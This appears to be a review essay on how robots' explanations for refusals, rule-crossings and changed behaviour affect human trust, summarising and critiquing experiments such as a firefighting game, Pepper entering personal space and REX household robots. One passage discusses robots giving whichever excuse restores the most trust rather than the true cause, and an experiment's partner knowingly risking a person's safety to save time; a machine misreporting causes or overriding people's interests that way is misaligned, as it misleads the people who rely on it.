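### The robot that declined to help

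Webb and colleagues designed a firefighting game that 38 people, split into two groups of 19, played with a robot companion for about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the robot declined the player's call for help. It told players in one group "I'm busy" and players in the other that it had to help someone evacuate first. It soon came back and cooperated for the rest of the game. Nine times during the game, players rated how much they trusted the robot at that moment on a scale from 1 to 10. They also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after playing.

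| Measure | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the robot declined | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Rating just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Rating at the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Questionnaire before the game | 70.59 | 72.20 |
| Questionnaire after the game | 64.24 | 66.41 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, by 3.85 points for players who read "I'm busy" and by 3.21 for those who were given the reason. By the end, players who knew the reason had almost returned to their earlier rating, while the others had regained only about half of what they lost. The final ratings differed statistically significantly between the groups (p = 0.026).

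In the river mission, an explanation prevented trust from falling, while in the burning building it mainly helped trust recover. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal first and think about the reason later. It may also matter that the player in the burning building needed help with the fire, which the robot was still withholding even when it gave a good reason. The robot at the river was still leading its partner to the supplies.

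The later recovery could be a sign of good calibration. A player who was told that the robot left to help somebody evacuate can treat the refusal as an exception, and the robot's cooperation afterwards supports that view. A player who was told only "I'm busy" cannot predict when the robot will be busy again and has good reason to stay wary. But players never saw the evacuation, so an invented one would presumably have had the same effect. The robot also had a good reason for every refusal, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation would have helped players tell justified refusals from unjustified ones.

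The questionnaire gives much weaker support. Webb and colleagues report that scores fell significantly among players who read "I'm busy" (p = 0.047) but not among those who got the reason (p = 0.090), and they take this as further evidence that the explanation helped. But the two falls were nearly the same, at 6.35 and 5.79 points. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that the groups differ. Showing that would require a direct comparison of the two falls, and a difference of about half a point is unlikely to be significant.

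Webb and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores from before and after the game with the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for separate groups of people, although the same people answered both times. A test for paired scores could have given a different result in either group. Players also completed the first questionnaire before the training session, when they had not yet met the robot, so their answers recorded what they expected of it. Some of the fall in scores may therefore be ordinary disappointment rather than a reaction to the refusal.

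Ratings on two individual questions, about the robot's integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, rose among players who got the reason and fell among those who did not. One would expect an effect here, since a refusal casts doubt on the robot's commitment more than on its competence. This is only weak evidence, though, because the questionnaire had many questions and the groups were small.

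Some of the same researchers had already studied a similar loss of trust with real robots. For *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Sobhani, Webb and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had searched an unfamiliar area with two wheeled robots that stopped responding for a while. Most thought that proper communication or an explanation could repair trust. One more guarded participant said, "I'd go back to like half trust", knowing that the robot could cut out for a long time.

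That answer seems well calibrated, because a robot that starts working again has still shown that it can stop. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, similarly argue that a team needs enough trust for the task, which may be less than it had at the start, and they warn against overtrust. By that standard, a final rating of 7.89 is not automatically better than one of 6.21. In the firefighting game, a near-complete recovery of trust is easy to defend because the robot had been right to decline, but the same recovery would be a bad sign after an unjustified refusal.

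### The robot that crossed the line

Welzel and colleagues studied a conflict over personal space. Twenty people aged 23 to 70 each sat at a small table doing a dot-to-dot puzzle, with a line of red tape about a metre away. The researchers told them that the tape marked their comfort zone and that no robot should cross it. After about seven seconds, Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, approached to "scan" the puzzle, which required it to come half a metre inside the line. A researcher operated the robot, so it could respond to whatever the participant said.

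Each person went through this four times, with the rounds in varying order. In two rounds, Pepper asked whether it could cross the line, and in the other two it crossed without asking. In one round of each pair, it also explained that it needed information for its next task and had to come closer to collect it. Pepper gave this reason together with the question when it asked permission, and only after crossing when it did not.

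After each round, participants answered six questions on topics such as comfort, predictability and trust, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single score. Asking permission had a large effect (F = 23.84, p < 0.001), where F compares the size of an effect with the random variation in the scores. Giving a reason had no significant effect (F = 0.49, p = 0.491), and it did not matter significantly more when the robot crossed uninvited (p = 0.19). People trusted Pepper slightly less when it explained an uninvited crossing than when it did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

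The interviews help explain these scores. One participant compared Pepper's question to a visitor asking from the doorway to come in. Another was offended by the uninvited crossing and hesitated to show the robot the drawing. Hearing the reason eased the discomfort but did not make the behaviour acceptable. Others found the robot rude or "sassy" when it crossed without asking, particularly when it then announced what it needed. Some participants said the explanation made them trust the robot more, so there was some disagreement that the average does not show.

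Welzel and colleagues conclude that people trust a robot more when they have control over the conflict. That is probably right, but their experiment varied more than control. By asking its question, Pepper also warned people that it was about to move. A robot that crossed without asking broke a rule that the researchers had stated only minutes before. One participant preferred the question because it made the robot's next move clear. Testing a robot that announced its approach and then came in regardless would help separate the value of a warning from the value of a choice.

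### Why the results differ

The experiment may have missed a modest benefit because it had only 20 participants. But each participant rated Pepper both when it gave a reason and when it didn't, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between separate groups of the same size. The observed effect was also close to zero. A larger sample might reveal a small benefit, but probably not one as large as in the river mission.

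The repeated rounds are a more serious problem, because someone who has heard why Pepper needs to come closer still knows it in the next round, when Pepper gives no reason. Varying the order spreads this knowledge evenly over the conditions but cannot remove it. Kox and colleagues and Webb and colleagues avoided this by using separate groups. With Pepper, only the first round allows a comparison unaffected by earlier explanations, and just five people started with each version.

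Pepper also had less to explain. It asked people to hold up their paper in every round, so the purpose of the request soon became clear without an explanation. Two participants said that the task was too simple to need one. The river and the evacuation, by contrast, were out of sight, and people could only learn about them in time from the robot's message. An explanation can only help if it tells listeners something they do not already know. This is perhaps the best account of the disagreement, because it requires no special assumption about personal space.

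Timing may have contributed. One participant said that a reason given after the crossing offered no comfort, and that the robot should explain beforehand or not at all. But the reason made no significant difference when Pepper gave it beforehand either, perhaps because Pepper also asked for permission, which left little for the reason to add. Welzel and colleagues did not test a robot that gives its reason beforehand and then crosses without asking, which would have been the closest match to the robot at the river.

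Welzel and colleagues suspect that the intrusion did too much damage for an explanation to repair. Other research gives this some support. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier navigation study in which invading personal space reduced trust more than stopping abruptly or turning corners badly, and Webb and Hunt cite a review in which explanations worked less well after severe violations. However, severity cannot be the whole answer, because ratings of the firefighting robot dropped by more than three points out of ten and the explanation still helped them recover.

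The robot's priorities may matter more than how upset people were. The firefighting robot was helping someone out of a burning building, whereas Pepper was doing a task of its own. In a 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues, a partner led 44 students close to an explosion on a virtual mission. When the partner blamed a weak sensor, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered. When it said it had knowingly taken the risk to save time, ratings of its benevolence fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7 on a 5-point scale. The experiment shows that an explanation can make matters worse, but it cannot show how much trust would have recovered without one, because every participant heard an explanation.

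A reason can also justify an action by saying which norm or value it upheld. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people, in which justifications restored trust in robots better than plain explanations did. "I need to go help someone evacuate" comes close to being a justification, since hardly anyone would dispute the value of getting a person out of a fire, but Pepper's need for information does not. This difference would explain the conflicting results, but that remains a guess because the experiments differ in so many other ways.

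Finally, participants at the river and in the burning building had no control over what the robot did, so an explanation was the most they could get. Kox and colleagues recommend that a robot ask permission before it does something unplanned, or that the team agree in advance when it may act alone. Webb and Hunt go further for moral dilemmas. They think a robot that must choose between its task and helping to evacuate a civilian should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate. In the firefighting game, the player would then have decided who got help first.

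Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for approval. Perhaps people want to be asked when their own space or priorities are at stake, but would rather not be asked when the robot is only correcting its own mistake. If so, the robot would ask the worker at the bench before putting the next station's needs first, but would only give a short explanation when driving around a pallet.

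When a robot asks for permission, each yes or no is also an act of reliance, which ratings do not record. Welzel and colleagues analysed trust scores rather than these answers, and they gave Pepper the same legitimate task every time. If Pepper had sometimes had a poor reason to cross the line, and participants had been able to recognise it, their answers would have shown whether hearing the reason helped them refuse in the right cases.

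## Experiments on what the explanation says

Kox and colleagues' riverbed robot announced its turn and gave its reasons in the same message, so we cannot tell from the experiment which part kept people's trust. Other researchers have tried to separate the effects of the parts by comparing different explanations of the same behaviour.

The robot at the cabinet bench could tell its worker five things about the brackets.

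| Content | Sample sentence | What the worker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | "I am bringing the brackets before the panels." | Rearrange the bench |
| What caused it | "A pallet is blocking the panels." | Look for the pallet, or move it |
| Why this alternative | "The brackets are the only other parts you can start on now." | Disagree with the choice, even if the pallet is real |
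| How sure the robot is | "I am about 80% sure that it is a pallet." | Decide whether to walk over and check |
| What it will do next | "I will bring the panels once the way is clear." | Plan the next hour, and see later whether it was true |

The first item on the list, the new order, is obvious as soon as the brackets arrive, so announcing it does little more than spare the worker a moment of surprise. It helps to separate the cause from the choice, because a pallet may really be in the way and brackets may still be a poor thing to bring. A stated confidence of 80% helps only if the robot is right about 80% of the time when it gives that figure. A statement about the next step is useful because the worker can test it. If somebody moves the pallet and the robot keeps bringing brackets, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

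Researchers who compare explanations of unexpected behaviour have mostly varied the first three. LeMasurier (2024) summarises earlier results showing that people find an explanation easier to understand, and more desirable, when it gives a reason for an action, and that a history of the robot's recent actions helps non-experts find and solve its errors. These results are not directly about trust, but a person who does not understand an explanation can hardly use it to decide whether to go along with the robot.

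### Why the robot left its path

In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo tested explanations for a change of behaviour that was not necessarily an error. They showed 148 people videos online of a robot in an urban search-and-rescue scenario. The robot first searched along its planned path, then left it in a later video. The robot and its human teammate held a debriefing after each search, and the researchers compared four versions of the debriefing after the detour.

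Ratings of trust, ability, benevolence and integrity all fell after the detour. They fell least when the robot explained why it had left the path in a way that showed it was aware of its surroundings. At the cabinet bench, such a robot would say "I saw a pallet in front of the panels" rather than "My plan has changed".

A reason like this names a cause, but it also suggests that the robot's sensors work and that it uses what they detect to plan. People may be responding to that sign of competence as much as to the cause. If so, a robot that mistakes a shadow for a pallet would benefit just as much.

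Participants also shifted responsibility from the human to the robot once it had taken the detour, which seems reasonable if nobody had told it to go that way. This may be why the cause matters so much after a change, since the original plan no longer justifies what the robot does and it needs another reason.

The participants in this experiment only watched the mission. They had no task to finish and nothing to lose if the robot was wrong, so their ratings measure perceived trustworthiness but are weak evidence of how much they would rely on the robot. Lyons and colleagues also examined which explanation best protected trust, not whether people can tell a well-founded detour from a mistaken one.

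### A robot that substitutes its own solution

In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied household robots that do something else when they cannot carry out a request. In one story, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household is having the counter painted and has told the robot to keep off it, so the robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table. The researchers call the blocked request a failure and the substitute a "repair", but the robot is also adapting its plan to a second instruction.

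The online study used six stories, each involving one or two of three problems: a vague request, a clash between two users, or a task beyond the robot's physical abilities. Each story went to 27 people, for a total of 162. Everyone read four versions of one story, in random order, and rated their trust and satisfaction after each one. They also wrote a few sentences on whether the robot's action was appropriate and whether its explanation was helpful, and the researchers sorted these answers.

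| What the robot did | What it explained | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Substitute action | The type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Substitute action | The reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Substitute action | The reasons for the conflict and for the substitute | 76.5% | 93.2% |

People trusted the robot more in all three versions where it took a substitute action than when it did nothing. The online study cannot show what the explanations added, because it had no version in which the robot took a substitute action without explaining it. People may have trusted the robot more simply because it tried. Many of them gave this reason, and one said that an inactive robot made the user feel disregarded.

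The experiment can show what fuller explanations add to a thin one. The robot did the same thing in the last three versions, yet the share of people who called its action appropriate rose from under half to over three quarters. Trust was also significantly higher when the robot gave reasons than when it named only the type of conflict. In 45.8% of the answers about the thinnest explanation, participants said it was not enough. One participant, told that the request conflicted with existing rules, asked, "but what rules? Why?"

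Adding the reason for the conflict raised approval of the action by about 20 percentage points, and then adding the reason for the substitute raised it by about another nine. But the robot never gave its reason for the substitute alone, and approval had less room to rise by the time that reason was added. Each person also read all four versions, so someone who had already seen the full explanation may have rated a less complete one lower because of what it left out. The percentages are also rough, since about one person in seven called the explanation helpful in the version that had none.

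Some participants used the explanations to revise their mental model of the robot. In 24% of the answers about the two fuller versions, participants said that the details helped them understand what the robot could do and how to word future requests. This seems to help calibrate trust, but people can also infer too much from one explanation. One sensible choice of table is weak evidence that a robot is "capable of knowing what is best to do", but a participant who read about the groceries described it that way and planned to ask for them to go in "the kitchen" next time and let the robot choose where.

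Approval of the substitute also depended on the story. In three of the six stories, between 11% and 23.4% of participants found it inappropriate. In the other three, 37%, 51.9% and 65% did, and participants who objected cited risks involving safety, privacy and what the researchers call complexity, meaning extra work or cost for the user.

Lee and colleagues then invited 24 people to meet a wheeled social robot called Temi in person, and assigned eight of them to each risk. Each participant gave the robot a task, saw on a storyboard what it had done instead, and asked it to explain.

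| Risk | Substitute in the online story | Called it inappropriate online | Called the risk severe in interviews | What many interviewees wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Opened the back door for the dogs instead of walking them | 65% | 7 of 8 | Stop and consult the user |
| Complexity | Took flowers from another vase instead of from the garden | 51.9% | 5 of 8 | Act alone only if the likely cost is small |
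| Privacy | Cleaned the counter instead of the table, going by the user's routine | 37% | 4 of 8 | Act alone within limits set by the user |

The interviewees also wanted different explanations for different risks. When safety was at stake, they wanted the details promptly so that they could decide what the robot should do. When the robot might make extra work, a short summary was enough if the extra work was minor, with more detail on request. For example, they accepted a robot that sorted toys into the wrong places, but not one that spilled the groceries. When privacy was at stake, they wanted to know where the robot got its information.

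The second study did include a substitute with no explanation, but the researchers interviewed participants and did not collect trust ratings, so it does not fill the gap in the first study. The interviews show what people think they would want from such a robot, which is useful to a designer but may not match what they would do when busy.

The online results are more encouraging about calibration than most in this field. If we count the three risky substitutes as unsound and the other three as sound, on average about 83% of people approved of a sound substitute and 49% of an unsound one, so people did not accept every substitute just because they were given a reason. The 34-point difference has the same form as the discrimination measure.

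The figure needs heavy qualification, however. The researchers did not decide beforehand which substitutes were unsound but identified the risks from the objections, so the calculation is partly circular. Participants said whether they approved of an action in a story rather than relying on a robot, and each judged only one story. The percentages combine all three explanations, so they cannot show whether a fuller reason made people more or less willing to accept the open back door. Anyone can also see from the story that dogs may run off through an open door, so people could judge the action without judging whether the stated reason was true.

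In the privacy story, the explanation also revealed what the robot had learned about the user. The robot cleaned the counter because the user usually did so before dinner, and some people had not expected it to have that information. One called the behaviour "creepy" and asked how the robot had learned the routine. A vaguer explanation might have avoided this reaction, but it would have told the user less about what the robot was recording.

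### The reason that restores the most trust

People react differently to the same change depending on the cause the robot gives. According to Webb and colleagues, Bai and Chen tested this in 2024 with a navigation task in which a robot departed from a person's instruction. The robot blamed something external, its own lack of ability, or a failure of integrity, or it gave no explanation. Blaming an external cause restored trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity was the least effective explanation. Bai and Chen drew on attribution theory, which concerns how people assign causes to events. An event with an external cause is poor evidence about the robot itself.

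That inference is sound when the reason is true. Suppose the robot brings the brackets first and could give any of three reasons: a pallet is blocking the panels, its gripper keeps slipping on them, or it has put the supervisor's target ahead of the worker's request. Bai and Chen's result suggests that blaming the pallet would harm trust least. But the worker should respond differently to each cause, by moving the pallet, keeping clear of the gripper, or talking to the supervisor. A worker who is told about a pallet when the gripper is at fault will look for a pallet that isn't there, and may later stand under a panel that the robot cannot hold.

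The explanation that restores the most trust may therefore not be the true one. Anyone who chose a robot's messages by their effect on trust ratings would tend to choose messages that cite external causes, whatever had really happened. This could happen without anyone deliberately lying. A programmer might test several stock explanations and have the robot use the one that scored best whenever its software could not identify the cause.

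Blaming the surroundings does not always work best, though. Zhang (2021) compared apologies that blamed the robot, apologies that blamed something else, denial, and no repair after three kinds of technical failure. Across 743 observations, attribution theory explained only part of the differences in trust, and the kind of failure and the kind of repair each had separate effects. People may also take an external excuse as a denial if they can see that the robot was at fault. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation.

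In the 2025 experiment with the explosion, the partner was supposed to detect explosives. Kox and colleagues compared two reasons that both attributed the cause to the partner: a weak sensor and a deliberate choice to save time. Each student went on two missions and heard one of the reasons on each. Both messages acknowledged that the partner had exposed the student to danger. Half of the students had a robot partner and half had a virtual soldier, but the type of partner made no significant difference to trust.

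| Rating out of 5 | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak sensor:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Deliberate choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming a weak sensor repaired trust much better than explaining the behaviour as a choice. Students also liked the partner that made the mistake more than the one that made the choice, but they were not significantly more willing to take it on another mission.

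The result looks different when judged by calibration. Ratings of the partner's ability rose after it said its sensor had been too weak to detect an explosive, though a partner with that sensor may well miss the next one. Kox and colleagues suggest that some students separated the partner from its equipment. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect", as if the decisions were sound and only the data were bad. That distinction helps an engineer choose between new software and a new sensor, but the person walking behind the robot is in the same danger whichever part is at fault.

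The fall in benevolence after the deliberate choice, by contrast, was probably a good adjustment, because the partner had shown that it would accept danger to the student to save time, and it might do so again. Kox and colleagues similarly argue that explanations of either kind may help people gauge a partner's limits and priorities. The explanation that repaired less trust may therefore have left people with the more accurate view of their partner.

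The two messages differed in more than the cause they gave. The one about the weak sensor began "I failed to advise you correctly", which the researchers acknowledge is close to an apology, while the one about time pressure contained no such admission. Part of the difference may therefore be due to the admission rather than the cause. Some of the recovery in ability may also be due to the minutes that passed without another explosion.

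Designers can still draw a practical rule from these experiments. A robot should give the true cause of its change of behaviour, as far as its software can identify it, and designers should compare only different wordings of that cause for their effect on trust. If an honest reason such as "I put the supervisor's target first" lowers trust, the remedy is to change the priority or agree on it with the worker in advance.

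### How much detail to give

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) studied how much a robot should say when it keeps running into problems. Over four rounds, 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot helped Baxter, a two-armed robot, fill a shelf with 16 household objects. Baxter handled seven without trouble. With the other nine, it could not pick the object up, could not carry it, or could not reach the right place on the shelf, so the person had to help.

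The robot gave its explanation at one of three levels of detail. When it could not place an object, the robot in the short version said that it had failed and asked the person to place the object. In the medium version, it added that it had failed because the destination was out of reach. In the full version, it also mentioned the step that had just succeeded, and asked the person to put the object on the part of the shelf that it could not reach. The robot shook its head in every case.

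Detail made no difference when the robot failed to pick something up, because everyone could see the problem and solve it. But when the robot could not place an object, only 2 of the 11 people who heard the short explanation put it where it belonged in the first round, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the full one. Many of those who got it wrong probably used the upper shelf because they didn't realise the robot had been aiming for the lower one. Success did not always rise with detail. When an object was too heavy to carry, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the short version, 6 of 11 with the medium one and 32 of 33 with the full one.

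Khanna and colleagues describe the full version as having more context and history, but it also contained a more precise request. The medium version had already given the cause, so the full version's mention of the unreachable part of the shelf may have been what helped people find the right place. People who have to act may benefit more from a clear statement of what is needed than from a longer account of what went wrong.

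People's ratings of their satisfaction with the explanation did not differ significantly between the three levels after the first round (p = 0.29), although success in placing objects had roughly tripled. People who used the wrong shelf presumably did not know it, so they had no reason to complain. Tabatabaei and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in trust between their robot arm's vague apology and its specific one, though they could have missed a small difference. The two studies suggest that ratings can be a poor guide to how much detail people need, particularly when people do not notice what they have misunderstood.

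In *REX*, ratings did rise with detail, probably because the readers knew they were missing something. People will obviously wonder why groceries are on the wrong surface, but they have no reason to ask about an object on the wrong shelf if they don't know which shelf was right.

Hearing the full explanation every time would be tiresome, so Khanna and colleagues also tested explanations that got shorter. They compared five groups of 11 people. In three groups, the level of detail stayed the same throughout. Another group heard the full explanation first, then one level less detail each round until the robot said nothing. The last group heard the full explanation in the first round and the short one after that.

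| People who placed the object correctly, out of 11 | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 2 | 2 |
| Always full | 8 | 8 |
| Full, medium, short, then nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Full, then always short | 7 | 4 |

(The paper's own table labels the two rounds the other way round, but its text fits the figures only in this order.)

In the third round, three groups heard the same short message, and the two that had heard the full one earlier did better. This suggests that a detailed explanation can keep helping after the robot stops repeating it. However, the difference in success was not statistically significant, and much of the advantage had disappeared by the fourth round. Khanna and colleagues conclude that shortening the explanation gave results comparable to always giving it in full. That conclusion rests mainly on the lack of a significant difference between groups of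 only 11 people, even though 4 out of 11 is half of 8 out of 11.

The experiment studied failures and did not measure trust or its calibration. Some of its findings should still apply to a robot that adapts successfully, because people need to hear what they cannot see and what they need for their next step, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A request for help is less likely to carry over, because a robot that drives around a pallet may need nothing from the worker except acceptance. That makes misunderstandings harder to spot, since there may be no misplaced object to reveal them.

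Shortening the explanation is also riskier for adaptations. Baxter's arm was too short for the lower shelf in every round, so an explanation from the first round was still true in the fourth. An adapting robot may do the same thing for different reasons on different days. If a pallet has blocked the panels three mornings in a row, "Brackets first again" may be enough on the third. But if the cause on the fourth morning is a slipping gripper, the same message would leave the worker thinking a pallet was still in the way. The amount of detail should therefore depend on whether the cause is new as well as on how often the robot has made the change.

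A robot might instead adjust the detail to the person, by finding out when they are ready for a shorter explanation. In *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior*, Naoum, Khanna and colleagues (2025) used data on the facial expressions, gaze and gestures of 55 participants to predict when a robot's explanation of a failure would confuse someone. They then built and evaluated a mechanism that changes the level of detail to suit the person, and call the results promising.

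This could save a lot of repetition, and it would probably work for adaptations too, as long as people look puzzled when an explanation is too short. But misplaced trust is a different problem from confusion. A worker who wrongly assumes that the pallet is back will look calm, so nothing will prompt a robot that watches only for confusion to mention the gripper.

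## Experiments on when the explanation is given

The robot at the cabinet bench also has to choose when to explain why it is bringing the brackets first, because the timing limits what the worker can do with the information.

| Moment | At the bench | What the worker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The robot has decided on brackets but not yet moved | Object, move the pallet or rearrange the bench |
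| As the change begins | The arm is swinging towards the bracket bin | Stop the robot, step back or get ready |
| After the change | The brackets are on the bench | Send them back, check the panels or plan for next time |
| When the worker asks | Any point at which the worker is puzzled | Whatever is still possible when they ask |
| At the next decision to rely | The worker is choosing whether to let the robot fetch the next load | Accept, check or fetch the parts themselves |

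An explanation can help people decide whether to accept a robot's change of behaviour only if they get it before or during the change, or if they can easily undo the change. A later explanation can still help them judge the robot's next change. An experiment on timing should therefore specify which decision the explanation is meant to improve.

A worker who asks a question is ready to listen to the answer, but people ask only if they notice something odd. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved and whether it shook its head, and participants said in all six versions that it should explain. A robot might instead explain whenever its behaviour is likely to surprise someone. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention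 Robots* (2025) examines whether people want explanations more when they are more surprised.

### Explaining a problem before it happens

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared a robot that explained a failure afterwards with one that predicted the failure and explained it in advance. They showed 186 people online videos of Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, in a mock gearbox factory. Fetch had to move a screw from a bin to a caddy that held the parts of a kit. An experimenter caused one of three problems: the bin was empty, the bin moved while the robot was looking for screws, or the caddy was out of reach. Each person watched three videos, each showing a different problem and a different version of the robot's software.

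All three versions used a behaviour tree, a plan that divides a task into subgoals and actions and records whether each action succeeds. A plain behaviour tree detects a problem only when an action fails. The proactive version added "assumption checkers", which monitor the conditions that an action depends on. One continuously checks that the head camera is still supplying new images, and others run just before or after a particular action. If a condition is not met, the robot can report the problem before it attempts an action that would probably fail.

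The checkers also let the robot report why an action failed, while the plain tree records only that it failed. If Fetch cannot pick up a screw, the bin may be too far away or something may be blocking the camera, and a helper needs to know which.

| | No reason, after failure | Reason, after failure | Reason, before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | "I could not complete my task." | "I could not (subgoal) because I was not able to (action)." | "(Failed assumption) so I will not be able to (subgoal)." |
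| Trust, out of 7 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Perceived intelligence, out of 7 | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time", out of 7 | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| "Should have explained sooner", out of 7 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 |
| Chose the right cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Chose the right cause: moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Chose the right cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
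| Preferred this version | 7 people | 49 people | 127 people |

People trusted the robot more when it explained the problem in advance than when it explained it afterwards (p = 0.003), and they trusted it least when it gave no reason. With the advance explanation, they were also better at identifying what had gone wrong and more confident in their answers.

However, the two explanations differed in content as well as timing. The later one named the step that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The earlier one named the underlying cause, for instance that the caddy was too far away. To separate the effects of timing and content, LeMasurier and colleagues would have needed a robot that named the cause after failing, or one that warned of the failure without naming the cause.

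Their results suggest that the content of the message mattered a good deal. The two later messages came at the same moment, so the 0.42-point difference in trust between them must be due to their content. Moving from the later explanation to the earlier one, which changed both timing and content, added 0.39 points. People even rated the timing of the later explanation as more appropriate than the timing of the message that gave no reason (p = 0.0048). One person who saw the message without a reason complained that the robot had stood still for quite a while and then explained nothing. LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that people expect a message with little detail to come sooner.

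Timing probably mattered too. Ratings of whether the robot should have explained sooner were more than a point lower for the earlier message than for the two later ones, which did not differ significantly from each other. The improvement in identifying the cause is harder to attribute to timing, since people told that the caddy is too far away can simply repeat it.

The viewers could not move the caddy or stop the robot. Early warnings are useful mainly because they leave time to act, so this experiment may have understated their practical value. It may also have overstated how much people would like them at work, because the viewers had nothing else to do and the predicted problems were all real.

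### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, came closer to varying only the timing. Thirty-two people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated self-driving car. Three times in each drive, the car did something unexpected but reasonable, such as changing its route. In one drive, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and in another, within one second afterwards. In a third, it explained what it proposed to do and, seven seconds later, asked the person to approve or refuse. In the remaining drive, it gave no explanation. The order of the drives varied from person to person.

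Trust ratings were higher when the car explained beforehand than when it explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). When the researchers averaged the ratings for the two kinds of explanation, the result did not differ significantly from the ratings for no explanation (p = 0.482). If they had tested only explanations given afterwards, they might have concluded that explaining made no difference to trust. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives.

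People gave the car that asked permission lower trust ratings than the one that explained and then acted (p = 0.04), and considered it less intelligent. However, when they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, they placed these two about equally high. Asking may make a car seem unsure of something it ought to know, such as whether to stop for a police car. Pepper, by contrast, asked about the participant's comfort zone, which the participant could judge better than the robot.

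The messages had the same structure but described different events. Before acting, the car said that it was slowing down for an oversized vehicle, rerouting around traffic, or stopping for an approaching emergency vehicle. After acting, it said that it had changed lanes because of an emergency vehicle on the shoulder, changed lanes again because of a "roadway obstruction" (a truck that had stopped abruptly), or rerouted around another obstruction. Passengers may have trusted the car less when it explained afterward because the events were more alarming, or because "roadway obstruction" is vaguer than "oversized vehicle". A better design would have rotated the events among the four conditions.

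A passenger and the worker at the bench both depend on a machine that may change its behaviour for a reason they cannot see, and both may be startled if it moves without warning. The similarity is probably greatest when a person and a robot are physically connected, as when they carry a table together and a sudden turn by the robot pulls the person sideways.

But the passengers had no task for a spoken message to interrupt, and the researchers told them that they could not take control once the car was driving itself. An early explanation therefore let them prepare for the change but not prevent it, except in the drive where the car asked permission. Seven seconds would give a worker at the bench enough time to clear a space for the brackets, or to tell the robot to wait while somebody moves the pallet. We can learn little from the experiment about whether workers would use that time well,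 because all of the car's actions were reasonable and passengers could trust every one without making a mistake.

Du and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a car asked the driver to take over and only then explained why. Drivers understood the reasons better but did not trust the car significantly more. That could be a good result for calibration, since a better understanding of why a car needs help should not necessarily raise trust in it.

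When people dislike what the robot is about to do, explaining it in advance can reduce trust. Stange and Kopp (2021), in *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, tested a social robot that explained an undesirable behaviour either before or after carrying it out. People considered the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it first, although the researchers had expected the early explanation to help. Unplanned analyses showed that people who heard the explanation first felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but also less in control. They trusted the robot less and were less interested in further contact with it.

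Perhaps people find something unwelcome worse when they know it is coming and cannot prevent it. Explaining in advance also makes clear that the robot is acting deliberately, whereas people might otherwise take its behaviour for an accident. *Tell Me Why (and What)! Self-Explanations for Autonomous Social Robot Behavior* (Stange, 2022) concludes that the best time to explain depends on the social situation.

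The lower trust may have been appropriate, if the early explanation helped people see that the robot was about to do something they had good reason to dislike. The two experiments could then be consistent, because the car's passengers heard in advance about sensible actions and the social robot's users about an undesirable one. Early explanations would have helped people judge when to trust a machine, raising trust in the first case and lowering it in the second. This is only a hopeful interpretation, because the experiments used different machines, tasks and participants.

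### Announcing a change without being asked

Zhu and Williams (2020) report that people trust a robot more when it explains its actions beforehand without being asked. *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020) describes an experiment on this question in detail. The experiment is unusually close to shared work, because the robot changed its priorities while the person was busy with another part of the task.

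Participants sat at a computer and explored a board on which each square required resources of certain colours. After each move, they had to solve an arithmetic problem. A small wheeled robot behind them "collected" one colour at a time by turning to face a coloured block. Every 45 seconds, its software reconsidered which colour to collect and chose the one with the smallest value of

**amount collected ÷ amount needed**

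Participants could override the robot by pressing a button. The screen showed roughly how much of each colour they had, but they had to turn round to see which colour the robot was collecting.

Each person completed one session with a silent robot, one with a robot that announced its next colour, and one with a robot that also explained its choice by saying that the person was low on that colour and would probably need a lot of it. Of the 32 participants, 21 provided usable trust ratings and 17 usable video recordings.

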